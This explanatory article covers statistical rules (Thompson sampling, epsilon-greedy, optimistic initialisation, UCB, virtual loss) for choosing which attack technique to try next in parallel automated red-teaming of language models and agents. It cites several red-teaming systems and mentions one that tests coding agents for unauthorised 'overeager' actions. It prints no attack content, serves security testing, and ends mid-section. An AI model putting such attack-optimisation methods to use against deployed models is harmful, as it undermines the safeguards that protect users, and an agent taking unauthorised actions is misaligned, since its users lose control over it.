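# Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy for choosing attack techniques in parallel automated red-teaming

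## How does adaptive red-teaming choose which attack technique to try next?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find how it fails. For a large language model, or an agent built on one (a model that reads documents, calls tools and acts on a user's behalf), the failures that matter are harmful answers and unauthorised actions. In automated red-teaming, a program writes an attack, sends it to the model, collects a success or failure label, and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. Some programs work through a fixed list, while adaptive ones use earlier results to decide what to try next. Most of the statistical rules for making that decision are older than language models, and the oldest, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933.

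The model or agent under test is the target. The red-teamer has a library of K techniques, each a different type of attack, and one run of one technique against the target is an attempt. Choosing among techniques requires only a label for each one, such as A or B, and not knowledge of how it works. Libraries vary in size. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), a system built for a red-teaming competition run by Amazon, chose among seven techniques. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) had ten, and *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) had 31. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) searches a taxonomy of 34 techniques, which are divided into 132 sub-techniques.

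Each attempt ends in a verdict of success or failure. Sometimes a program can supply the verdict, for example by checking whether a payment left an account in a simulated bank. Otherwise a second language model, the judge, reads the exchange and decides. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the judge as a function that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 for anything else. They average its output over all test cases to get the attack success rate (ASR). ASR differs from a technique's own success rate, which is the probability that an attempt with that technique succeeds against a given target. Suppose technique A succeeds 60% of the time and technique B 20%. Against the same target, a run that uses A for 90% of its attempts and B for the rest has an expected ASR of 56%, while a run that splits its attempts evenly has an expected ASR of 40%.

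Testers need to adapt because a technique's success rate varies between target models, so a ranking learned on one target is at best a hint about the next. Two of the techniques that Horal and colleagues built changed order between targets. The first succeeded 57.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and 77.5% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro, while the second succeeded 85.0% and 44.5% of the time. They also cite earlier measurements in which one published method fell from 34.5% to 17% between a smaller and a larger Llama model while another rose from 18.7% to 36%.

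So the tester has to learn the rates afresh from few attempts. Damianakis and Psounis cap the number of attempts because each one requires a full run of the agent. Their most thorough configuration allows at most 529 per scenario (a scenario is one user task paired with one attack goal), or about four for each sub-technique in the library. A technique that succeeds 30% of the time will fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time, so even with 529 attempts, a tester who spread them evenly would be unable to tell many useful techniques from useless ones.

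### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces a machine with several levers, each with its own unknown payout, and can learn the payouts only by pulling the levers. Red-teaming fits the Bernoulli bandit, in which every pull yields a success or a failure. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines it by K actions, where action k succeeds with an unknown probability θ_k that stays fixed over time. The aim is roughly to collect as many successes as possible over T periods. In red-teaming, each action is a technique and each period is an attempt. Horal and colleagues and Ziakas and colleagues both explicitly treat techniques as the arms and the judge's verdict as the reward.

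This translation makes two assumptions. The first is that θ_k stays fixed, meaning nobody patches the target during the run, which is a mild assumption when testing one frozen model over a few hours. The second is that one θ_k is enough for each technique, which treats the attack goal and the wording of each attempt as noise around an average. This assumption is rougher, since a technique may work well for one goal and badly for another, so Horal and colleagues added a second selector that picks the category of harmful goal separately for most of their techniques.

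In the bandit problem, a tester picks a technique either to exploit or to explore. Exploitation means picking the technique with the best record, to get a likely success now. Exploration means picking one with little or no record, to find out whether it might be better. An attempt used for one purpose usually does little for the other. A tester who only exploits may settle on a mediocre technique because its first few attempts happened to succeed. Exploring all the time gives good estimates of all K success rates, but many of the attempts fail.

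Regret puts a number on the loss. For a single attempt it is the gap between the best available success rate and the success rate of the technique actually chosen:

regret at attempt t = max_k θ_k − θ_(x_t),

where x_t is the technique chosen at attempt t. Over a whole run of T attempts, Ziakas and colleagues write the expected total as

R(T) = T·μ* − E[X_1 + X_2 + … + X_T],

where μ* is the highest success rate in the library and X_t is 1 or 0 according to the verdict. Take three techniques with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and 300 attempts. Someone who knew the rates would use the first technique throughout and expect 180 successes. Round-robin, which goes through the library in turn and ignores results, gives each technique 100 attempts and expects 120. Its regret is 60. In practice nobody can compute regret during a red-teaming run, because μ* is exactly the thing that the tester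 does not know; researchers use it to compare rules in theory and in simulation. It also counts successes and nothing else, so a tester who wants a list of every technique that works has a somewhat different goal.

Some adaptive red-teaming systems don't use a bandit rule. Zhou and colleagues keep a memory of each attack's success rate and cost, and have a language model use it to pick the next attack. Damianakis and Psounis go through their whole taxonomy in a fixed order and adapt by rewriting failed attempts. Either approach may work well, but a bandit rule's mistakes are much easier to analyse than a language model's, because anyone can use the rule's formula and the verdicts so far to calculate the selection probability, the chance that the rule picks a given technique for the next attempt.

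### The rules when every verdict arrives before the next choice

The greedy rule estimates each technique's success rate from the verdicts so far and picks the technique with the highest estimate. It can get stuck on an inferior technique, and all the rules below try to fix this. Russo and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and whose estimates all start at 0.5. If the greedy rule tries the third action first and it succeeds twice, that action's estimate rises above 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.5, so the rule picks it again. With more attempts the estimate settles near 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the rule never tries the better actions. In ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand periods each, the greedy rule's average regret per period did not go to zero.

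**Epsilon-greedy** adds random trials. With probability 1 − ε it picks the technique with the best observed rate, the leader, and with probability ε it picks one of the K techniques uniformly at random. Because the random pick can also land on the leader, the selection probabilities are

- leader: 1 − ε + ε/K
- each other technique: ε/K

Ziakas and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and Horal and colleagues to 0.3. With seven techniques and ε = 0.3, the leader has a selection probability of 0.743 and each of the others 0.043. If the leader never changed, 200 attempts would give it about 149 and each rival between eight and nine. (Some versions make the random pick only among the techniques that are not leading, which gives the leader 1 − ε and each other technique ε/(K − 1). At these settings that changes 0.743 to 0.70, no great matter.)

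Epsilon-greedy is simple and cannot permanently exclude a technique, but its random trials ignore everything learned. Russo and colleagues give the case of one action with 600 successes in 1,000 trials, a second with 400 in 1,000, and a third with 2 in 5. The second is almost certainly worse than the first and deserves no more trials, but the third might be better, since five trials are too few to tell. Epsilon-greedy explores both equally, so half of the exploration that goes to these two actions is wasted, and the wasted share grows with the number of known failures. With a constant ε, the waste also continues for as long as the run lasts. In the example with rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a tester who has already identified the best technique and keeps ε at 0.1 still loses an average of 0.02 successes per attempt.

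**Optimistic initialisation** has no random trials at all. It is the greedy rule with a different starting point: every technique begins with an estimate at or above the highest rate it could really have. One way to do this is to credit each technique with c imaginary successes, so that after s real successes in n attempts the estimate is

(s + c) / (n + c).

Before any attempts, this estimate is 1 for every technique. With c = 1, a first failure lowers a technique's estimate to 1/2, so the next attempt goes to an untried technique, whose estimate is still 1. The program therefore explores more of the library as techniques fail. After a first success, the estimate stays at 1, level with the untried techniques, and the next choice depends on how the program breaks ties. A designer who wants every technique tried once can start the estimates above 1, for instance at 2, so that even a success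 lowers the estimate.

The size of c sets how long the optimism lasts. Suppose the best technique has settled at an estimate of 0.6. With c = 1, a rival that fails its first attempt drops to 0.5 and is not tried again unless the best technique's estimate later falls below 0.5. With c = 5, the same rival drops only to 5/6 and needs four straight failures to fall behind. A small c therefore lets the rule settle quickly, but one unlucky verdict can rule out a good technique. A larger c reduces that risk but uses many attempts to bring down the starting estimates. Apart from ties, the rule is deterministic, so for any given record one technique has a selection probability of 1 and all the others have 0.

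**Thompson sampling** keeps more than a single estimate per technique. It keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the technique's success rate given the verdicts so far. The starting distribution, the prior, is usually Beta(1,1), a flat line from 0 to 1 that treats all success rates as equally plausible. The beta family suits this job because updating it is only a matter of counting. If a technique's true success rate is p, a success has probability p and a failure has probability 1 − p, so after s successes and f failures Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to

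p^s · (1 − p)^f,

which is the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). As *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out the step, a technique at Beta(α, β) moves to Beta(α + 1, β) after a success and to Beta(α, β + 1) after a failure. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows around the mean as the counts grow. The other techniques' posteriors do not change.

Thompson sampling draws one random value from each technique's posterior and tries the technique with the highest value. After the attempt, it updates that technique's counts and draws again from every posterior. Each value is a plausible success rate, such as 0.43. Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading it as a simulated success or failure.

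A technique with a long record has a narrow posterior, so its draws vary little. One with a short record has a wide posterior, so it occasionally produces a draw high enough to be selected. Thompson sampling selects each technique with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best in the library. In the example where three actions have 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, 400 in 1,000 and two in five, Russo and colleagues put the selection probabilities at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The last figure matches a hand calculation, in which two successes in five from a flat prior give a Beta(3,4) posterior, and a draw from it exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.18. In their simulation with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Thompson sampling was choosing the best action by the final period in an overwhelming majority of runs.

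*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound on expected regret of order √(K·T·ln T) for Thompson sampling with beta priors, where K is the number of techniques and T is the number of attempts. Divided by T, this shrinks towards zero, so the average loss per attempt vanishes in a long enough run. The bound is much less useful at red-teaming scale. For one scenario in AutoPI, with K = 132 and T = 529, the expression comes to about 660, leaving aside the unstated constant in front. That is more than the total number of attempts, so the bound rules out almost nothing for a few hundred attempts over a large library.

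**Upper confidence bound**, or UCB, is the rival that red-teaming experiments most often include. It picks the technique with the highest value of

observed rate + c·√(ln n / n_i),

where n is the total number of attempts so far, n_i the number that went to technique i, and c a constant; Horal and colleagues use 2 and Ziakas and colleagues √2. The second term is a bonus for being little tried. After 100 attempts it is 0.68c for a technique with ten of them and 0.30c for one with fifty. A technique with no attempts has an infinite bonus, so UCB starts by trying everything once. Like optimistic initialisation it involves no randomness beyond ties, but its optimism renews itself, since the bonus of a neglected technique creeps up as n grows.

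William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for two-armed problems in clinical trials, where each arm was a treatment. According to Russo and colleagues, researchers largely ignored it for decades, though several reinvented it independently, until two articles showed how well it performed in practice. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) credits Chapelle and Li (2011) with examining its practical side and Agrawal and Goyal (2012) with analyzing it theoretically. For epsilon-greedy, Ziakas and colleagues cite Sutton and Barto's 1998 reinforcement learning textbook, which also covers optimistic initial values. For UCB, they cite 2002 work by Peter Auer and co-authors.

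### Five attempts on three techniques

To compare the rules, suppose that technique A fails on its first two attempts, B succeeds twice and then fails, and C succeeds once and then fails. These outcomes are the same under every rule, but the order in which they occur depends on which techniques the rule chooses. Ties go to the earlier letter. Epsilon-greedy uses ε = 0.1 and, as in the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2), so an untried technique starts at 1/2. Optimistic initialisation uses one imaginary success per technique, and UCB uses c = √2. For Thompson sampling, the brackets show the probabilities of selecting A, B and C just before the draw.

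| Attempt | Epsilon-greedy | Optimistic initialisation | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fails | A fails | A fails (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | A fails |
| 2 | B succeeds | B succeeds | C succeeds (0.17, 0.42, 0.42) | B succeeds |
| 3 | B succeeds | B succeeds | B succeeds (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) | C succeeds |
| 4 | A fails (random pick) | B fails | C fails (0.07, 0.47, 0.47) | B succeeds |
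| 5 | B fails | C succeeds | B succeeds (0.10, 0.64, 0.26) | C fails |

Epsilon-greedy switches from A to B after A fails, because A's 1/3 is below the 1/2 of the untried B and C. B then succeeds twice, which raises it to 3/4. On the fourth attempt, epsilon-greedy picks at random, which happens one time in ten, and selects A again, though C was equally likely. B fails on the fifth attempt and falls to 3/5, still ahead of C at 1/2. C remains untried and has only a 0.033 probability of being selected on each attempt while B leads.

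Optimistic initialisation leaves A for the same reason and stays with B through two successes, because B's estimate remains at 1 and B wins the tie against C. It switches to C only when B fails and B's estimate drops to 3/4. If the estimates had started at 2, B's first success would have lowered its estimate to 3/2, and C would have come next.

Under Thompson sampling, no technique is certain to be chosen at any step. After A's first failure, its chance of selection falls from a third to a sixth, and the two untried techniques share the rest. C happens to get the highest draw and succeeds. By the third attempt, C has the best record and a selection probability of 0.60, but if the draws are 0.40 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.58 for C, B gets the attempt. A's failure lowers its chance of selection without excluding it, and after C fails at the fourth attempt, A's chance rises from 0.07 to 0.10.

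UCB first tries each of the three techniques once. B and C then have equal scores, and the tie-break selects B for the fourth attempt. Before the fifth attempt, B has succeeded in both of its attempts and C in its only one, so both have an observed success rate of 1, but C has the larger bonus and is chosen. Five attempts are too few to rank the methods by their successes (two for epsilon-greedy, three for each of the others), and different luck would change the order.

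### Why attempts run in parallel

All of this assumed that each verdict arrives before the next choice. Damianakis and Psounis's program works that way within a scenario. It proposes one attack, runs the target once, and observes the result before proposing another. This is the best case for any learning rule, but it is slow. Their larger benchmark has 949 scenarios with up to 529 attempts each, or about half a million attempts at most. If each attempt took one minute (an assumed figure, for scale), running that maximum serially would take almost a year.

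Part of the delay comes from the attempt itself. Many techniques are conversations in which the attacking program must read each reply before writing the next message, so adding hardware doesn't shorten the sequence. The competition that Horal and colleagues entered used five-turn conversations, and one of their techniques continues to the fifth turn even after succeeding, in case a later reply is worse. An agent may also call several tools before it does anything that a judge can score.

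The next step is to judge the attempt. Shen and colleagues use a jury of different language models that act as grader, critic and defender and debate before they vote, so one verdict takes several more model calls. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) runs programmatic checks on the agent's whole sequence of actions and uses a language model for the ambiguous cases. The servers that host these models can handle many requests at once, so a tester with 50 workers, each able to run one attempt, would not want to leave 49 of them idle while the selector waits for a single verdict. Rate limits cap the number of workers, but the cap is usually well above one.

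When each scenario has its own separate search, as in AutoPI, a tester could run hundreds of scenarios in parallel and still have every search wait for its own verdicts before choosing the next technique. However, no search would use the others' results. A tester who wants to know which techniques work on a target overall would naturally use one selector that pools results from many workers. That selector has to choose techniques while earlier attempts are pending, meaning that they have started but don't have a verdict yet.

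This happens in two forms. In the first, the selector chooses a whole batch, waits for all of its verdicts, updates, and then chooses the next batch. He and colleagues use this pattern. Each run has eight rounds. In each round, two language-model "experts" propose up to eight tests apiece, and the results guide the next round. The selector therefore makes at most 16 choices between updates and 128 in a run. Whether the 16 tests run simultaneously makes no difference to the statistics, because they are all chosen before any of their verdicts arrive.

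In the second form, verdicts return one by one. The selector starts an attempt on every worker, and each time a worker finishes, it updates the record and gives that worker a new attempt. With 16 workers, the seventeenth choice uses one verdict, the eighteenth uses two, and every choice from the seventeenth on is made with 15 earlier verdicts still missing. In batches of 16, the number missing rises from none for the first choice in a batch to 15 for the last, an average of 7.5. Batches therefore leave fewer verdicts missing on average, but they take longer because all the workers must wait for the slowest attempt before any can start again.

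In both forms, the selector has to choose several times from a record that has changed little or not at all. This affects a rule that draws at random very differently from a rule that always produces the same choice from the same record.

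## What happens to each rule when a whole batch is chosen before any result arrives?

Within a batch, the selector makes its last choice from the same record of verdicts as its first, so a rule that looks only at verdicts, and ignores pending attempts, has the same selection probabilities throughout. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits*, use this fact to work out how much of a batch each technique gets. If the batch has n attempts and technique k has selection probability w_k, the expected number of attempts with k is

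E[N_k] = n · w_k.

When no results arrive until the whole batch is chosen, a rule with no randomness gives the entire batch to one technique. A rule that draws at random makes n separate draws from the same set of probabilities, so the batch tends to be more mixed when those probabilities are spread more evenly across techniques.

### A batch of 40 attempts

Suppose the next batch has 40 attempts to divide among three techniques. Technique A has succeeded in 8 of its 10 attempts so far, B is untried, and C has failed in all 10 of its attempts. The table gives the expected number of attempts for each technique. The last column gives the expected number of successes in the batch, using each technique's posterior mean under a flat prior as its success rate (0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.083 for C).

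| Rule | A | B | C | Chance that B gets no attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 37.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 28.8 |
| Optimistic initialisation | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 30.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.00001 | 27.5 |

Epsilon-greedy makes a greedy choice nine times in ten, and every greedy choice in this batch is A because the estimates don't change until the batch ends. With the (s + 1)/(n + 2) formula used earlier, those estimates are 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.083 for C. A also gets a third of the random picks, so its selection probability is 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933, or an expected 37.3 attempts out of 40. B and C each have a probability of 0.033, or 1.3 expected attempts. If A's first 8 successes were lucky and its real rate is 0.4, a serial run could stop favoring it after a string of failures,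 but a batch run would still make all of its 37 or so attempts with A.

The delay does not affect the random picks, because they don't depend on the verdicts. Over 400 attempts with ε = 0.1, the rule makes 40 random picks on average, whether the verdicts arrive after every attempt or after every 40. Epsilon-greedy therefore has a guaranteed minimum rate of exploration in a batch, unlike a purely greedy rule. That rate is low, though, and a batch of 40 has a 26% chance (0.967 to the power of 40) of containing no attempt with B.

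Optimistic initialisation goes to the other extreme. With one imaginary success per technique, the estimates are 9/11 for A, 1 for B and 1/11 for C, so B gets all 40 attempts in the batch. More imaginary successes would not change this, because B's estimate would still be 1 and the others would still be below it. In a serial run, the same rule would use far fewer attempts on B. If B really succeeds half the time, its first failure comes after two attempts on average, and the rule would usually go back to A at that point.

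UCB also sends all 40 attempts to B, because its bonus for an untried technique is infinite. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li attribute UCB's difficulties with delayed feedback to its being deterministic, which makes it repeat a poor choice until the next update.

### Where Thompson sampling's shares come from

Thompson sampling's posteriors stay fixed during a batch, but the rule draws new samples from them for every attempt, so consecutive attempts can use different techniques. Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan (2021) run the rule this way in *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling*, and *Smooth Sequential Optimisation with Delayed Feedback* (2021) gives this randomness as its reason for using Thompson sampling with batch updates.

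The expected shares follow from one integral. Technique k gets the attempt if its draw lands at some value x and every other technique's draw lands below x. Adding this up over all possible values of x gives

w_k = ∫ f_k(x) · ∏_{j≠k} F_j(x) dx, for x from 0 to 1,

where f_k is the posterior density of technique k's success rate and F_j(x) is the posterior probability that technique j's success rate is below x. Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, gives this formula for success-or-failure outcomes.

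The same integral is also the probability, given the verdicts so far, that k has the highest true success rate in the library. The tester doesn't know the true rates, but the posteriors describe where they are likely to be. Technique k is the best if its true rate is some x and every other true rate is below x. The draws and the unknown rates have the same distribution, so k is as likely to have the highest rate as the highest draw. In a batch of n attempts, Thompson sampling therefore gives each technique an expected number of attempts equal to n times the posterior probability that it is the best. As Scott points out, the program never has to calculate that probability, because choosing the highest draw already selects each technique with the right frequency.

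In the example, A's posterior is Beta(9,3), B's is Beta(1,1) and C's is Beta(1,11). Leave C out for a moment. B's posterior is flat, so the probability that B's rate is above x is simply 1 − x. Averaging over the possible rates of A,

P(B beats A) = E[1 − θ_A] = 1 − 9/12 = 0.25.

C's posterior puts probability (1 − x)^11 above x, so

P(C beats A) = E[(1 − θ_A)^11] = (3 · 4 · … · 13) / (12 · 13 · … · 22) ≈ 0.00011.

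C also has to beat B to be the best of the three, which lowers its probability to about 0.00005. A batch of 40 would therefore include 0.002 attempts with C on average, or one attempt in roughly 500 batches. The correction to the other two shares is too small to matter, so A gets 30 attempts and B gets 10.

B gets those ten attempts because nothing is known about it, and there is a one-in-four chance that it is better than A. C has almost no chance of being better than A, given its poor record. Epsilon-greedy's random picks don't take this difference into account.

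The counts in any one batch will vary around these averages. The 40 choices are independent, so the number that go to B follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 2.7 and falls between 5 and 15 in about 96% of batches.

Thompson sampling spreads a batch more widely when past results leave more doubt about which arm is best. Scott compares an arm that has 20 successes and 30 failures with a rival that has only two successes and one failure. The first arm has a lower observed rate, but its probability of being better is still around 18%. When the rival has 20 successes and 10 failures, the same observed rate with ten times the data, that probability falls to 0.8%. In a batch of 40, the first arm would get about seven attempts at 18% and usually none at 0.8%. With a long record and a clear leader, Thompson sampling appropriately repeats one choice almost as often as the greedy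 rule does.

### One draw per attempt

This result depends on making new draws for every attempt, which is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose a program instead draws once from each posterior at the start of the batch and uses the winner for all 40 attempts. The expected counts are still 30 for A and 10 for B, so checking the long-run averages would not reveal the mistake. But like the greedy rule, the program now repeats one technique for the whole batch, except that it picks the technique at random (A three times in four, B one time in four). The standard deviation of B's count rises from 2.7 to 17.3.

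A tester can also remove the randomness from the counts. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling to Control for Time-Varying Effect* (2020) describes batch updating in which the program first works out each technique's probability of being chosen, then divides the batch in proportion. In the example, A would get exactly 30 attempts and B exactly 10 every time. This takes some extra computation because the program needs the probabilities themselves, which it can estimate by making a few thousand draws and counting how often each technique comes first. It also has to round small shares. C's 0.002 of an attempt would round to zero in every batch, whereas with separate draws C is very occasionally tried.

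Some testing systems use a third version, which ranks the draws. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for "overeager" behaviour, meaning unauthorised actions taken during an ordinary task. Its selector chooses among 120 cells, each combining one of 24 kinds of unauthorised action with one of five ways of expressing the user's consent. In each round, it makes one draw per cell, sorts the cells by their draws, and runs one test from each of the top ten, so no cell can appear twice. The selection is also subject to a minimum and a maximum for each kind of action.

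*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* describes a similar method for a library of 30 attacks.

For each harmful request, the scheduler in this 2026 paper draws one value per attack, sorts the attacks by those values, and tries them in order until one succeeds or it has made five attempts. The verdicts change the order only for later requests, so each request works like a small batch that can stop early.

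Ranking changes how often each technique is chosen. A technique still takes first place with the posterior probability that it is the best, but it makes the top ten with the probability that it is among the ten best. This makes little difference early in a run. With 120 cells and equal posteriors, ten separate draws would cover 9.6 different cells on average, against exactly 10 with ranking. The difference grows later. If one cell became far more productive than the rest, separate draws would give it most of the batch, while Qu and colleagues' selector would still give it one test in ten. That suits a tester who wants variety and will accept fewer successes.

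### What the next batch looks like

In the 40-attempt example, the expected number of successes is 30 for greedy, 28.8 for epsilon-greedy and 27.5 for Thompson sampling. Compared with greedy, Thompson sampling gives the tester ten verdicts on B but 2.5 fewer expected successes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens afterwards.

One batch of results can be enough to nearly eliminate B or make it the main technique. Suppose A succeeds in 24 of its 30 attempts. If B succeeds in five of its ten, the probability that B is better than A falls from 0.25 to 0.03, and Thompson sampling will give B only about one of the next 40 attempts on average. If B succeeds in nine of its ten, the probability rises to 0.69, and B will get about 27.

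Epsilon-greedy takes longer to discover a good B. Suppose B's true rate is 0.9 and its single attempt in the batch succeeds. Its estimate becomes 2/3, still below A's estimate of about 0.79, so A gets another 37 attempts. B needs at least three straight successes to take the lead, which will usually take two or three batches at 1.3 attempts per batch. A program that uses the raw observed rate can instead switch to B too soon. One success in one attempt is a rate of 100%, so B would get 37 attempts in the next batch even if it were a poor technique that succeeded by chance.

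Under optimistic initialisation, the batch provides a lot of information about B but none about any other technique. If B succeeds in 20 of its 40 attempts, its estimate drops to 21/41, or 0.51, and the whole of the next batch goes to A. If B succeeds in 36, its estimate is 0.90 and it gets all 40 attempts again. Either decision is probably correct, but the tester has used many attempts to reach it. For a technique that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.16 after ten attempts and 0.08 after 40, so the last 30 attempts only halve the error. The same 30 attempts with A would have produced 22 or 23 successes.

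Some systems test only one strategy per batch. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, runs many samples of one strategy in parallel but evaluates different strategies one after another, so that it is clear which strategy produced which results. This makes some sense there, because the system invents new strategies as it goes and must evaluate each one before deciding whether to refine it. The argument is weaker for a fixed library, because each attempt is labeled with its technique, so the results of a mixed batch are just as easy to separate afterwards.

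### The first batch

A run starts with no verdicts. If all K techniques have the same prior, each is equally likely to be the best, so Thompson sampling gives each an expected 1/K of the attempts. Horal and colleagues start all seven of their techniques from Beta(1,1), so each would get about seven attempts on average in a first batch of 50.

Under epsilon-greedy and optimistic initialisation, all K techniques start with the same estimate, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties, which many descriptions of these rules leave out. The program may always take the first technique on its list, or it may choose at random, either separately for each attempt or once for the whole batch. The next table compares these three options for ten techniques and a first batch of 50.

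| Rule and tie-breaking | Attempts with the first technique | Attempts with each other technique | Techniques tried at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, equal priors | 5 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1), fixed order | 45.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Optimistic initialisation, fixed order | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Either of these two, random for each attempt | 5 | 5 | 9.9 |

All the figures are averages. If epsilon-greedy breaks ties at random for each attempt, its first batch is identical to Thompson sampling's, including the roughly 5% chance that at least one of the ten techniques gets no attempts. Breaking the tie once per batch is much less useful, because one randomly chosen technique still gets all the greedy choices.

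A programmer's code is likely to break ties in a fixed order by default. In Python's NumPy library, the argmax function returns the position of the largest value in a list, or the first such position if several values tie. A selector that calls argmax on a list of equal estimates will therefore send the whole first batch to whichever technique is listed first.

With optimistic initialisation, the problem continues after the first batch. Suppose all ten techniques succeed 30% of the time. The first batch of 50 goes to technique 1, whose estimate drops below 1. Technique 2 is now the first on the list with an estimate of 1, so it gets the second batch, and so on down the list. Technique 10 gets its first attempt in the tenth batch, after 450 others. In a serial run, the rule would leave each technique at its first failure, after 1.4 attempts on average, and reach technique 10 at about the 14th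 attempt. Under this rule, an eight-round run like those of He and colleagues would leave two of the ten techniques untried.

The same pattern appears in Scott's simulations. He gave ten arms true success rates between 0 and 0.1 and updated the record after about every 1,000 observations. His priors were flat, so an untried arm had an estimated rate of 0.5, far above the estimate for any tried arm. The greedy rules therefore gave each of the first ten batches entirely to a different untried arm. Their expected regret over that period was the same as if they had divided every batch equally among the arms, but it varied more from batch to batch because each batch's regret depended on a single arm.

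Scott then left out those ten batches and compared the rules on the rest. Over 100 simulated experiments, Thompson sampling had the lowest average loss and by far the smallest spread. But its average was not significantly better than that of one of the two greedy rules, and the greedy rules more often finished with no loss. Thompson sampling keeps trying the other arms for a while, and a greedy rule avoids that loss if it has already settled on the right arm. If it has settled on the wrong one, the greedy rule loses more.

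Random tie-breaking spreads a batch only when techniques tie for the highest estimate. In the 40-attempt example, B alone has the highest estimate, so optimistic initialisation gives it the whole batch however the program handles ties. If there were a second untried technique, random tie-breaking would split the batch between the two, about 20 attempts each, and A would still get none.

Thompson sampling's first batch is uniform only if the priors are equal, and a tester with results from earlier targets may prefer to base the priors on those results. The scheduler in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* starts each attack at Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1), where p is its past success rate, so the past results count for as much as five attempts on the new target. Even a prior this weak can decide most of the first batch. If the library held only two attacks, one with p = 0.8 that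 starts at Beta(5,2) and one with p = 0.2 that starts at Beta(2,5), and the scheduler drew separately for each attempt, a first batch of 40 would split 38.4 to 1.6 on average.

### When verdicts return one at a time

A deterministic rule often keeps repeating techniques even if the record is updated whenever a worker finishes. For example, with optimistic initialisation, fixed tie-breaking, 16 workers and attempts that all last about the same time, the first 16 attempts go to technique 1. When the first verdict comes back as a failure, the free worker starts on technique 2. The other 15 workers finish soon afterwards and also start on technique 2, because it has no verdicts yet and its estimate is still 1. Technique 2 therefore gets 16 attempts before any of their verdicts arrive. The workers go through the library in waves of 16, much as they would in batches.

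Thompson sampling would spread those first 16 attempts across the library. As each verdict arrived, it would adjust the probabilities for the next attempt.

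## Can epsilon-greedy and optimistic initialisation be repaired for batches?

In the 40-attempt example, optimistic initialisation gave the whole batch to B, the untried technique, because no estimate changed while the attempts were pending. But the selector can keep a record of the attempts it has started and use it to direct later choices to other techniques. Thompson sampling may only have an advantage over rules that ignore this record, so a fair test would compare it with the best batch versions of epsilon-greedy and optimistic initialisation.

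### Counting pending attempts as failures

The simplest repair treats every pending attempt as a failure until its verdict arrives. For a technique with s successes in n finished attempts, p pending attempts and c imaginary successes, the estimate becomes

(s + c) / (n + p + c).

In the example, A has 8 successes in 10 attempts, B is untried and C has failed 10 times. With *c* = 1, A's estimate is 9/(11 + *a*) and B's is 1/(1 + *b*), where *a* and *b* are their numbers of pending attempts. C's estimate starts at 1/11. If ties go to the earlier letter, the batch runs as follows.

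| Attempts in the batch | Technique | Its estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1/2 |
| 2–9 | A | 9/19 |
| 10 | B | 1/3 |
| 11–19 | A | 9/28 |
| 20 | B | 1/4 |
| 21–29 | A | 9/37 |
| 30 | B | 1/5 |
| 31–39 | A | 9/46 |
| 40 | B | 1/6 |

A gets 35 attempts, B gets 5 and C gets none, because the estimates for A and B never fall as low as C's 1/11. Setting 9/(11 + a) equal to 1/(1 + b), with a + b = 40, gives nearly the same split, with a = 35.8 and b = 4.2. When the verdicts arrive, the program replaces the provisional failures with the real results.

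The repair also fixes the first batch of a run. With ten untried techniques and 50 attempts, each technique's estimate drops from 1 to 1/2 as soon as it has one pending attempt, so the rule cycles through the library and gives each technique exactly five attempts. Thompson sampling draws independently for each attempt, so it can miss a technique.

Programmers of game-playing software call this device virtual loss. They use it in Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program evaluates moves by simulating many continuations of the game and a formula like UCB's picks the branch to simulate next. If several workers search the same tree, the formula can send them all down the same branch, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Watch the Unobserved*, call "collapse of exploration". *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) writes the repaired formula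 as

(w + 0)/(v + t) + C·√(log(V + T)/(v + t)),

where w is the branch's total reward, v its finished visits and t its pending ones, while V and T are the finished and pending visits to the parent branch. The zero is the provisional reward. A 2008 paper by Guillaume Chaslot and co-authors already described virtual loss, but nobody seems to know who invented it. According to *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), most Go programs use it, including AlphaGo. UCB with c = √2 and this correction would divide the 40-attempt batch about 22, 14 and 4, instead of sending all of it to B.

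### When provisional failures spread a batch too widely

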